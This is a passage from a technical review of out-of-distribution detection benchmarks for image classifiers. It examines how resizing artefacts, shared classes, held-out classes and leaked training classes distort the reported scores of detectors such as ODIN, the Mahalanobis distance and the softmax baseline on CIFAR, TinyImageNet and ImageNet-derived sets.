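| MViTv2 | 86.53% | 89.37% | 68.36% |
| EfficientViT | 85.01% | 88.87% | 71.64% |

All three networks named the dataset more accurately from the residuals than from the images. The strength of a residual indicates the image's original size. Resizing a 100×100 image to 224×224 loses almost no detail, so its residual is faint, while resizing a very large image loses most of its fine detail. Residuals also contain outlines, so they retain some of the image's content.

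The last column shows results for images shrunk to 112×112 and then enlarged to 224×224, which should blur the traces of the first resizing. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 percentage points to about 70%, still more than double chance. Some of the drop may be due to real detail lost in the shrinking.

Saleknia and Sabokrou removed content as a factor by generating 1,000 meaningless textures at 100×100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and feeding them to networks trained on the real collections. The three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640×640, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

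Their further claim, that the three collections hardly differ in content, has weaker support. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give altered copies of a picture similar features, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into three groups. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of the images. But clustering picks out the most prominent groups, which might be people, landscapes and products, and all three collections could contain plenty of each. A simple classifier trained on the same features with dataset labels reached 66.9%, so the features contain a good deal of information about which collection an image came from.

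These experiments show which traces are available, not which ones an out-of-distribution detector uses. A network built to identify an image's dataset trains on labelled examples from every dataset and will use any difference it detects between them. A detector normally trains on CIFAR-10 alone, so its training does not reward learning what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from LSUN. This is consistent with the small effect of the resizing method on the softmax baseline. ODIN falls between these cases because Liang and colleagues tuned it on images from each novel set, including any damage from resizing.

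## CIFAR-10 against datasets with the same or similar classes

Even with correct resizing, TinyImageNet is a flawed novel set for CIFAR-10 because some of its images show cats and dogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that accepts a TinyImageNet Chihuahua as familiar is arguably correct, but the test counts this as a mistake.

### Relabelling the cats and dogs

Yang, Wang and colleagues complain in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that such tests require a detector to tell CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. They estimate that around 15% of TinyImageNet's test images belong to CIFAR-10's classes, though their own count is 1,207 of 10,000, or 12%.

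They found these images by first matching whole TinyImageNet classes, such as three kinds of cat and six breeds of dog, to CIFAR-10 classes. They then searched the remaining classes by hand for pictures that contain an object from a CIFAR-10 class, such as a dog sitting in a bucket. The new benchmark counts all 1,207 images as in-distribution, along with 1,305 scene images from Places365 and two from LSUN.

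ODIN's FPR95 rose from 0.46% on the original test to 55.0% on the new one, and its AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8%. Yang and colleagues had also replaced the test images with TinyImageNet's validation images, which have public labels, and changed the shrinking method. Their appendix gives the results after each change. MCD, the third detector in the table, is a network with two classifiers trained to give different outputs on extra novel images.

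| Novel set for CIFAR-10 | ODIN, FPR95 | ODIN, AUROC | Energy, FPR95 | Energy, AUROC | MCD, FPR95 | MCD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, nearest-neighbour shrinking | 0.46% | 99.8% | 1.56% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour | 14.3% | 97.3% | 22.8% | 95.9% | 59.1% | 93.3% |
| Validation images, bilinear | 49.9% | 88.3% | 45.6% | 90.2% | 61.5% | 89.3% |
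| The same, after relabelling | 55.0% | 88.8% | 50.6% | 90.4% | 68.6% | 88.9% |

Relabelling accounted for little of the drop in performance. It raised ODIN's AUROC by half a point, while changing the shrinking method had lowered it by nine. MCD lost most of its advantage as soon as the validation images replaced the test images, although both sets were shrunk in the same general way. It had probably learned something specific to the original files.

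Relabelling made the FPR95 of all three detectors worse, even where the AUROC improved slightly. This is probably because the detectors assign lower confidence to TinyImageNet's cats and dogs than to most CIFAR-10 photographs. Once these images count as familiar, the threshold has to be looser to accept 95% of the familiar set, so it also accepts more of the truly novel images.

### The best score without recognising the source

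The original labels limit what a detector can score if it responds only to what an image shows. (The calculations here are not from Yang and colleagues.) Suppose that 15% of the novel set is truly familiar and that the detector ranks every truly novel image above every CIFAR-10 photograph. It cannot tell the remaining 15% from CIFAR-10 photographs, so it ranks those correctly half the time. Its AUROC is then

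0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925

With the counted share of 12.07%, the AUROC ceiling is 0.940. FPR95 has a corresponding floor of 11.5% of the novel set, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar photographs also accepts 95% of the 1,207 misplaced images. ODIN's FPR95 of 0.46% is far below that floor. To reach an AUROC of 0.998, a detector must rank the misplaced images as more novel than CIFAR-10's own photographs in at least 98% of pairs.

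The factor of 0.5 is the weak point, because it assumes that the misplaced images get the same scores as CIFAR-10 test images. They might legitimately get higher novelty scores, for example if most come from classes that are hard to recognise. In the most extreme case, they would all belong to one CIFAR-10 class whose images get higher novelty scores than those of the other nine. The factor would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which raises the ceiling to 0.994, still short of 0.998. Differences within a class could raise it further, since a dog in a bucket is an unusual picture of a dog, but it is hard to see how they could account for 98% of pairs. ODIN's fall after the change of shrinking method also suggests that the images' source affects the scores.

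ODIN never trains on TinyImageNet, but Liang and colleagues tuned two of its settings on images from the novel dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measure how much a detector can gain from using such images. They fit detectors with images from a novel dataset and test them on other images from the same dataset, then repeat the test with detectors fitted only on other novel datasets. The difference between the two AUROCs is the gain from fitting on the tested dataset.

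For networks trained on CIFAR-100, tuning a single constant in this way gained 1.5 percentage points. A linear rule fitted to all the network's features gained almost 20, reaching an AUROC of 94.5% on datasets it had seen and 74.7% on new ones. A score with no fitting reached 80.8%, so the linear rule did worse on new datasets than no fitting. ODIN has only two settings to tune, which suggests that tuning explains a small part of its 99.8% and that most of the help came from the damaged images.

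### Removing the images

In OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues dealt with the overlap differently, by removing 1,207 overlapping images from TinyImageNet. They also removed 1,305 images from Places365 and, for tests with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, 2,502 from TinyImageNet. Park and colleagues, who follow the later version of the benchmark, give 1,203 instead of 1,207.

Removal makes the test fair for a detector that responds only to classes, but it does not help identify one that responds only to an image's source. The table compares two imaginary detectors. One perfectly separates images of CIFAR-10's classes from all other images, regardless of their source. The other perfectly separates CIFAR-10 images from TinyImageNet images, regardless of what they show.

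| Treatment of the 1,207 images | Class detector, AUROC | Class detector, FPR95 | Source detector, AUROC | Source detector, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as novel | 0.940 | 11.5% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Counted as familiar | 1.000 | 0% | 0.946 | 53.6% |
| Removed | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

After removal, the two detectors get the same perfect score. Only relabelling penalises the source detector, and even then its AUROC drops just slightly, to 0.946, because CIFAR-10's own photographs still make up nearly 90% of the familiar set. That AUROC is higher than any real detector's in the relabelled test. FPR95 shows the penalty much more clearly. To accept 95% of the familiar images, the source detector has to accept more than half of the TinyImageNet cats and dogs. It cannot distinguish these from the other TinyImageNet images, so it also accepts more than half of the novel ones.

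### When the source ought to count

Whether the source detector is wrong depends on its purpose. A hospital that replaces its scanner may want a warning that the images have changed, even though the patients have the same diseases. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) say in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a change in either the objects or the imaging process can make an input out-of-distribution, depending on the application. They call the choice of a novel set "a subjective design choice".

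Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classic task covers both new classes and familiar classes from new sources. They propose redefining the "distribution" as the distribution of labels alone, so that a detector should reject new classes and a classifier should handle familiar classes from new sources. They argue that a model that rejects every car photographed for another dataset would be of little use in a self-driving car. That seems right if the difference between the datasets is as negligible as they say.

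Their accuracy figures cast doubt on this. A ResNet-18 labelled 95.02% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they added the 1,207 TinyImageNet images to the familiar set, the network's accuracy fell to 92.54%. These figures imply that it labelled only about 72% of the added images correctly. The same calculation gives about 85% for the 1,305 images from Places365.

The classifier therefore makes more than five times as many mistakes on the TinyImageNet images as on CIFAR-10's. Awkward pictures and hard classes may contribute to this, along with the change of source. But whatever the cause, a user who wants to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong has some reason to be suspicious of these images. The ideal detector for that user would flag the 28% that the network gets wrong and accept the rest, but neither labelling scores detectors this way.

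The same network's lower accuracy could also raise the ceiling. If a detector ranked all misclassified images above all correctly classified ones, and could not otherwise tell the misplaced images from CIFAR-10's, the factor of 0.5 would rise to about 0.62, but the ceiling would rise only to 0.95.

### Overlap in the training images

Shared classes also cause problems in training. Yang and colleagues used the TinyImageNet training set as the auxiliary data for Outlier Exposure. With the cats and dogs left in, the network is trained to classify a CIFAR-10 cat with high confidence but to give every class equal probability for a TinyImageNet cat. It can do both only by telling which dataset an image came from.

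Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that training on another dataset's images can lead a detector to overfit the differences between sources. The results for Outlier Exposure fit this. Compared with the softmax baseline on the same type of network, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 92.7% to 96.4% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 87.4% to 86.2%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.0% to 91.9%.

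Yang and colleagues' remedy, UDG, sorts the labelled and auxiliary images into 1,000 clusters by their features. If more than 80% of a cluster consists of labelled images from one class, say cats, the auxiliary images in it join the training set as cats. The other auxiliary images are still used as outliers. This raised the AUROC to 91.0% on CIFAR-100 and 97.5% on SVHN, but accuracy recovered only to 92.9%. Peng and colleagues think that forcing every auxiliary image into one of two groups introduces too many errors, so they sort the images by energy and discard the doubtful ones in the middle.

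### CIFAR-100 as a near novel set

CIFAR-100 avoids most of these difficulties. Its photographs come from the same collection as CIFAR-10's and are the same size, so a detector can rely much less on differences in source to tell the two datasets apart. Yang and colleagues count all 10,000 of its test images as novel, although many of its classes resemble CIFAR-10's. For example, CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which resemble the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10.

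OpenOOD therefore counts CIFAR-100 as a near novel set for CIFAR-10, along with TinyImageNet without the removed images. Park and colleagues explain that the division into near and far sets is based on image content only for the CIFAR benchmarks. ImageNet's classes are so varied that similarity is hard to judge, so a novel set counts as near if detectors perform poorly on it. This means that near sets for ImageNet are harder than far ones by definition.

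Winkens and colleagues wanted a number instead of two groups. They argue that near cases are commoner in practice, since a medical system will meet patients with unusual combinations of diseases more often than a completely broken sensor. Their measure of nearness is the confusion log probability:

CLP = log( average over novel images x of Σ_k p(k | x) )

The sum runs over the ID classes k. The probabilities come from classifiers trained on labelled images from both datasets, with the novel classes included as separate classes. The CLP therefore measures how often a classifier trained to recognise leopards would still label one as a cat, a dog or another CIFAR-10 class. If the average probability of this is 10%, the CLP is −2.3, and if it is 0.1%, the CLP is −6.9.

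The CLP, computed separately for each CIFAR-100 class, ranged from about −7 to −1. The higher a class's CLP, the harder its images were to detect for a Mahalanobis detector trained on CIFAR-10. Leopards were among the near classes, while oranges and oak trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10, were among the far ones. An AUROC for the whole of CIFAR-100 therefore averages over easy and hard classes, only some of which are near CIFAR-10.

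The measure works well here because both datasets come from the same collection. When two datasets come from different collections, a classifier trained on both can avoid confusing their classes by recognising which dataset an image came from. For example, shrinking TinyImageNet images with nearest-neighbour sampling leaves speckle, so the measure could rate TinyImageNet dogs as far from CIFAR-10 dogs even though they belong to the same class.

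Winkens and colleagues use a small artificial example to explain why near classes are hard to detect. Two classes of points differ in their first coordinate, and the novel points stand out only in their second. A classifier needs only the first coordinate, so its features can discard the second, and the AUROC is 0.67. Adding contrastive training, which pulls altered copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart, favors features that keep both coordinates, and the AUROC rises to 1.00. In the CIFAR experiment, contrastive training improved detection in every case, most of all for the near classes.

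### The same detectors on CIFAR-100 and SVHN

The next table compares Park and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with those for SVHN. All use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As before, the last column shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel images, which here come from CIFAR-100.

| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, SVHN | Photographs wrongly flagged, CIFAR-100 |
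|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 87.2% | 88.9% | 91.5% | 53.1% |
| ODIN | 82.2% | 83.6% | 84.6% | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.6% | 84.8% | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| Energy | 86.4% | 88.8% | 91.8% | 66.6% |
| ViM | 87.8% | 89.6% | 94.5% | 49.2% |
| KNN | 89.7% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 37.6% |
| ASH | 74.1% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| FOLD | 89.5% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 44.1% |

Every score except ASH does worse on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN, but the size of the drop varies widely. The Mahalanobis distance and ViM drop the most, by 7.6 and 6.8 points. Both are sensitive to rarely used feature directions, and SVHN's house numbers probably stand out in those directions because they look so unlike the training images. CIFAR-100 images, such as those of leopards, come from the same collection as the training images, so they are less likely to stand out.

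The softmax baseline's AUROC is only 4.3 points lower on CIFAR-100 (87.2%) than on SVHN (91.5%). CIFAR-100 shares its source with CIFAR-10, so most of the baseline's success can't depend on differences between sources, though they might still account for some of its score on SVHN. The AUROC makes the baseline look better than it is, however. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the baseline has to flag more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, twice the share it flags to catch 95% of the SVHN images.

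TinyImageNet is easier to detect than CIFAR-100 with all eight scores, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. OpenOOD classifies both as near-OOD, but TinyImageNet differs from CIFAR-100 in source and classes, and either difference could explain the gap.

Larger pretrained networks have widened the gap between scores on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and compares each image with the names of the familiar classes and with texts that describe other things. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, its AUROC is 99.97% on SVHN, 98.5% on TinyImageNet and 91.8% on CIFAR-100. CLIP must have seen plenty of numbers in training, so a house number is novel here only in the sense that it is missing from the list of ten classes. The SVHN score leaves almost no room for improvement, so CIFAR-100 is a more useful test for detectors of this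 kind.

### Near sets that are easier than far ones

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the novel set, the order of difficulty is less predictable. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the softmax baseline's AUROC over three training runs as 78.5% ± 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 78.4% ± 1.1 on SVHN, so the near set is no harder than the far one. The baseline does best on TinyImageNet, another near set, at 82.1%, and worst on MNIST's handwritten digits, at 76.1%. The classifier's uncertainty about its own test images lowered its score on SVHN and evidently affects the other novel sets too.

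In the tests of Park and colleagues, by contrast, the Mahalanobis distance does much better on the far set than on the near one, with 70.7% on SVHN and only 55.9% on CIFAR-10, which is not much better than guessing.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Outlier Exposure does better on the near sets than on the far ones, the reverse of the expected order. *AOE* (2026) reports that on OpenOOD v1.5 it averages 88.3% on the near sets and 81.4% on the far ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it averages 94.8% on the near sets and 96.0% on the far ones. The auxiliary images in this benchmark come from ImageNet, as do TinyImageNet's, so one of the two near sets has the same source as the images that the network learned to reject. The averages don't separate the result on TinyImageNet from the result on the other CIFAR dataset, which doesn't come from ImageNet.

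## Holding out classes and matching image sources

A held-out-class test takes its familiar and novel images from a single dataset. An experimenter might train a network on every CIFAR-10 class except cats, then check whether the detector flags the cats among the test photographs. The experimenter repeats this for each class, training ten networks in all, and averages the ten scores. The same people collected and shrank all the images, so a detector cannot rely on the kind of speckle that distinguished the shrunken LSUN scenes.

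### Why only a new class should raise the alarm

Ahmed and Courville recommend this as the default test for networks that recognise objects. They argue that the task determines which changes matter. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly to a network that classifies scenes, but a network that identifies objects should recognise the bed regardless of its setting. Wanting the second network to be less sure of the bed would, they say, mean wanting a biased model. A network should therefore cope with a new camera or stronger compression and flag only semantic shifts.

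Their practical examples include a website that identifies species from naturalists' photographs, which should refer unknown species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool, which should not force a new disease into a known category. In such cases, novel images are rare and look much like familiar ones, and nobody has examples of them in advance.

The argument convincingly describes what users want, but it is less convincing as a rule for detectors, because a warning is the next best outcome when a classifier cannot correctly classify images from a hospital's new scanner.

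Ahmed and Courville want many splits because any single held-out class may differ from the rest by accident, and a fixed split could favour a method that exploits that difference. They also discourage the opposite design, in which a detector learns one class, such as cats, and treats the other nine as novel. People who need a model of a single class usually want to find subtle variations of the same object, but the novel classes in this design are different objects, such as trucks. When the whole test set is used, 90% of the images are also novel, so random guessing has an average precision of 90%.

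### Results with one class missing

Ahmed and Courville trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet three times for each held-out CIFAR-10 class. They used similar networks for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, and for five groups of related ImageNet classes. They fixed ODIN's settings beforehand, because tuning them would have required novel images. The table gives average precision, with images from the held-out class as the positives.

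| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% | 96.0% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 85.8% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 88.2% |

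These scores are far below the softmax baseline's 94.0% on the shrunken LSUN scenes, but much of the gap comes from the rarity of the novel images. If a detector flags 80% of novel images and 10% of familiar ones, 89% of its alarms are correct when the two kinds are equally common, but only 47% are correct when one image in ten is novel. Ahmed and Courville chose average precision because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare novel images are, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in use.

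Even allowing for rarity, the scores leave a lot of room for improvement. They do show some recognition, at least on CIFAR-10, where the mixture of three Gaussians that beat ODIN on the shrunken scenes gets only 11.2%. ODIN beats the softmax baseline by 0.6 to 3 points throughout.

Scores differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline scores 49.1% for deer and 14.1% for automobiles. On ImageNet, it scores 11.1% for ambulances, barely above chance for the car classes, and 13.0% for the spider *Argiope aurantia*, which is below chance because the chance level is higher for the spider classes.

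Training the network to recognise quarter turns as well as classes raised the CIFAR-10 average to 40.2%, and the score for cats from 38.1% to 53.1%. Ahmed and Courville think the extra task pushes the network towards features of whole objects. The gains on the ImageNet groups were under two points. Hiding a patch near the centre of each training photograph also made the classifier slightly more accurate, but detection stayed about the same, at 34.4%, so better classification alone evidently doesn't guarantee better detection.

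### Biases within one dataset

Classes from the same image source can still differ in more than their subject. Ahmed and Courville note that ringneck snakes are small, so people mostly photograph them held in a hand, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag images of a held-out snake class because of the hand, and the test would count them as correct detections.

Their results show little sign of this. The softmax baseline scores 20.2% on ringneck snakes against 18.6% on all the snakes, and 22.5% on race cars against 21.5% on all the cars. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The hand might affect other scores more, because it affects the softmax baseline only if it lowers the network's confidence.

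### Novel classes for ImageNet

Recalcati and colleagues note that this test can't be used on existing networks because it requires retraining. Many of these networks were trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which were selected from the roughly 21,000 in ImageNet-21K. The same procedure produced the whole collection, so the remaining classes seem to be an ideal source of novel images.

Many images in supposedly novel datasets show objects from the familiar classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the novel sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They found objects from the ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% of those from Species and at least 20% of those from every set drawn from ImageNet-21K. Sometimes the classes coincide, such as "hayfield" and "hay", and sometimes the object is incidental, such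 as a zebra in a picture of a striped texture.

Test images that contain a familiar class but are labelled as out-of-distribution penalise good detectors most. In one photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background, a strong network recognised the oranges, and its confidence counted as an error. A weaker network predicted squirrel monkey with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of one vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with the softmax baseline and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

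Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest from websites and other image collections, including ones of food, scenes and nursing-home objects. They checked every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and dropped any image in which an object from those classes was, or might have been, even partly visible.

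Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, gave priority to the source instead. They drew their novel images from ImageNet-21K and removed doubtful classes in several steps:

- They removed the 1,000 familiar classes and every class above or below them in ImageNet's hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which can contain ice cream.
- They removed all living things, because the hierarchy mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no recorded link to the class "cattle".
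- They widened each familiar class as far as it could go without swallowing another. A network that knows only dogs and vehicles may really have learned animals and vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal.
- They compared the remaining classes by eye and removed lookalikes, such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins.

The last step took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

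NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are each weaker where the other is strong. NINCO's images come from many sources, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky say could introduce hidden covariate shifts. ImageNet-OOD's images were checked less thoroughly, and the set contains no animals, plants or fungi, so it cannot test the detection of new species, the application that Ahmed and Courville put first. By contrast, more than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species.

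### How much of the newer detectors' lead remains

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, an earlier hand-picked set from a different source. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The largest logit is the network's highest class score before the softmax function, and the largest cosine is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and any class, which depends only on their directions.

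| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Largest cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH leads the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats the baseline by more than 0.9 points. The two sets also contain different classes, so the table alone doesn't prove that matching the image source removed ASH's lead.

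Other experiments in the same paper support that reading. When the experimenters zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. ViM had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%. The experimenters also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. The detectors performed at about chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they still tended to flag heavily blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar. A detector can therefore respond to blur even when the network has not learned to recognise objects.

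Even the largest logit's small gain is of doubtful value. On a ResNet-50, it was no better than the softmax baseline at separating novel images from correctly classified familiar ones (86.3% against 86.9%). The gain came from rating misclassified familiar images as more familiar, which raised their separation from novel images from 54.7% to 61.8%. But a user who wants warnings about mistakes would want those images flagged. Some researchers define the task that way, counting an image as familiar only if the network classifies it correctly. By that definition, the softmax baseline beats all eight newer scores on ImageNet-OOD.

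The results on NINCO depend much more on the network. The next table gives FPR95 averaged over the 64 classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance takes an image's distance to each class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole, which reduces the effect of features that make an image distant from every class.

| Score | Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K only | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only |
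|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.9% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| Largest logit | 37.8% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.5% | 60.0% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 31.2% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| KNN | 62.7% | 73.6% | 77.9% |

With the ResNet-50, most newer scores do worse than the baseline, which fits the results on ImageNet-OOD. With the pretrained transformer, the Mahalanobis distance nearly halves the share of novel images accepted. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested only convolutional networks without such pretraining, so their finding may not extend to networks with better features. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K could have exposed the transformer to some of the "novel" classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no sign that it helps substantially more with those classes than with the others.

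The best combination still accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the familiar sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested 17 kinds of simple artificial image. The Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted every completely black image. A camera with its lens cap on would produce such an image, but a test using only held-out classes would not reveal the problem.

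### When the held-out class was in the training data

A held-out-class test is valid only if the class is absent from training. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a benchmark of several types of scanned documents in which the experimenter had named memos as the novel class, although the training data included them. The detector switches off parts of a network, records how the network's features respond, and measures how far that response lies from the responses to training documents. Its AUROC on the memos was 0.326.

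Both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector included memos. The detector therefore correctly scored new memos as familiar, but these scores were counted as errors in the test. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the networks and refitted the detector, which raised its AUROC to 0.911. The AUROC of an ordinary Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

Balachandran proposes a check for this error that needs no retraining. It compares two AUROCs on the network's features. The first, A_sup, comes from a linear rule that learns from labelled examples to separate the supposedly novel class from the others. The second, A_unsup, is the better of the Mahalanobis distance and KNN, neither of which uses examples labelled as novel. The check flags a split when

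A_sup ≥ 0.95 and A_unsup < 0.65

A network learns to separate its training classes, so the linear rule can identify a leaked class almost perfectly. The other detectors miss it because it is part of the data that define "familiar". A hard class that is truly novel should be harder to separate than a leaked one, even with labels. For one such class, a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the linear rule reached only 0.882.

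Balachandran tested the rule on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean splits. The rule caught 18 leaks, missed two that both involved CIFAR-10 cats, and wrongly flagged one clean split. Refitting the detector without the suspect class, but with the same network, raised A_unsup from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. That increase is better evidence of a leak than a fixed threshold. However, the refitted score is not a fair result for a new class, because the network has still learned to recognise the suspect class.

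The 24 standard pairings in the audit combine two ID sets, six novel sets for each and two kinds of network. The rule flagged only CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, where the values of 0.953 and 0.635 were both just past the thresholds. This is a false alarm, since the CIFAR-10 images were never in the training data. Standard paired-dataset tests are very unlikely to contain this leak, so the audit mainly measures the check's false-alarm rate. The one real leak came from Balachandran's own earlier work, and the published method under study there had held its class out correctly. How common the mistake is elsewhere remains unknown.

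The audit counts CIFAR-10→STL-10 as a test with semantically near novel images, although nine of STL-10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10. Only the monkeys are new, so a detector that responded only to class, and couldn't tell which dataset an image of a shared class came from, would have an AUROC of about 0.55. In a result Balachandran doesn't discuss, the better of the two unsupervised scores reached 0.80 with the ResNet-50 and 0.77 with a vision transformer, so these scores must be responding largely to something other than new classes.

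### Ambiguous classes

Even a class left out of training may not be clearly novel. Recalcati and colleagues give the example of dressing rooms, beauty salons and closets, which can share lighting, colours and furniture. If a network learns two of them and the third is the novel class, its mistakes are understandable, and a user sorting photographs might not mind them.

The low score for automobiles on CIFAR-10 may have a similar cause. A network trained without cars can recognise trucks as wheeled road vehicles, since no other class fits that description. It might then confidently label a car as a truck, much as a network trained only on dogs and vehicles might accept a cat as an animal. The training images don't settle whether "truck" should include cars, and the experimenter knows the answer only from labels that the network never received.

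Balachandran cites a 2026 paper by Ascarate and colleagues showing that scores can collapse or even reverse when a held-out class overlaps with the familiar ones in feature space. They measure the overlap by counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours belong to other classes. On Balachandran's 52 splits, this count did no better than chance at finding leaks (0.52), because a leaked class usually forms its own cluster. An experimenter who wants to rule out both overlap and leaks therefore has to check for each separately.

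## What the pairings have in common and whether results carry over

The main pairings vary in how much their two datasets' subjects differ and in how easily a program can tell the datasets apart without recognising what the images show.

| Datasets | Subjects | Known low-level difference | Easier direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Animals and vehicles; house numbers | House numbers are smoother, and file size alone reaches an AUROC of 0.92 | Training on SVHN, at least for likelihood |
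| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags; digits | Digits have more black pixels and an empty border | Training on MNIST, at least for likelihood |
| MNIST and notMNIST | Handwritten digits; printed letters | Letters are more even and often thicker | Unclear, since notMNIST normally serves only as the novel set |
| CIFAR-10 and shrunken LSUN or TinyImageNet | Animals and vehicles; scenes or mixed objects, some of them shared | Speckle from shrinking, which a smoothness score detects with an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.91 | Unclear, since the shrunken sets normally serve only as novel sets |
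| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Similar but separate classes | None known | Training on CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 with one class held out | Nine classes; the tenth | Very little, since a model of pixel brightness barely beats chance | Does not apply |

Only the last two rows lack a strong low-level cue, and in both, the familiar and novel images come from the same collection.

Where results exist for both directions, detection is easier when the model trains on the simpler dataset, though the reason varies. Density models assign higher likelihood to smooth or mostly black images whichever dataset they train on. CIFAR-10 is simpler than CIFAR-100 only in having fewer classes, but this makes a classifier more confident on its own test images. Park and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did far better with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set than the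 other way round.

### Rankings across pairings

If all these tests measured the same ability, a detector that won on one pairing would usually win on the others. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues checked this in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021). They trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For each network, they took novel images from the other two datasets and from CelebA, STL-10, TinyImageNet and LSUN. They left out pairs with shared classes, which gave 16 tests. They used no novel images for tuning and repeated everything with a tenth of the training images.

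| Tests won, out of 16 | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against the softmax baseline | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis distance against the softmax baseline | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance against ODIN | 12 | 3 |

They conclude that no method is consistently better, by the strict standard that none beats another on all 16 tests. With all the training images, both newer methods beat the baseline on 14 tests, which is unlikely to be luck. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12, which is weaker evidence. Sixteen coin tosses give at least 12 heads about 4% of the time, and these tests are not independent, since they share three training sets.

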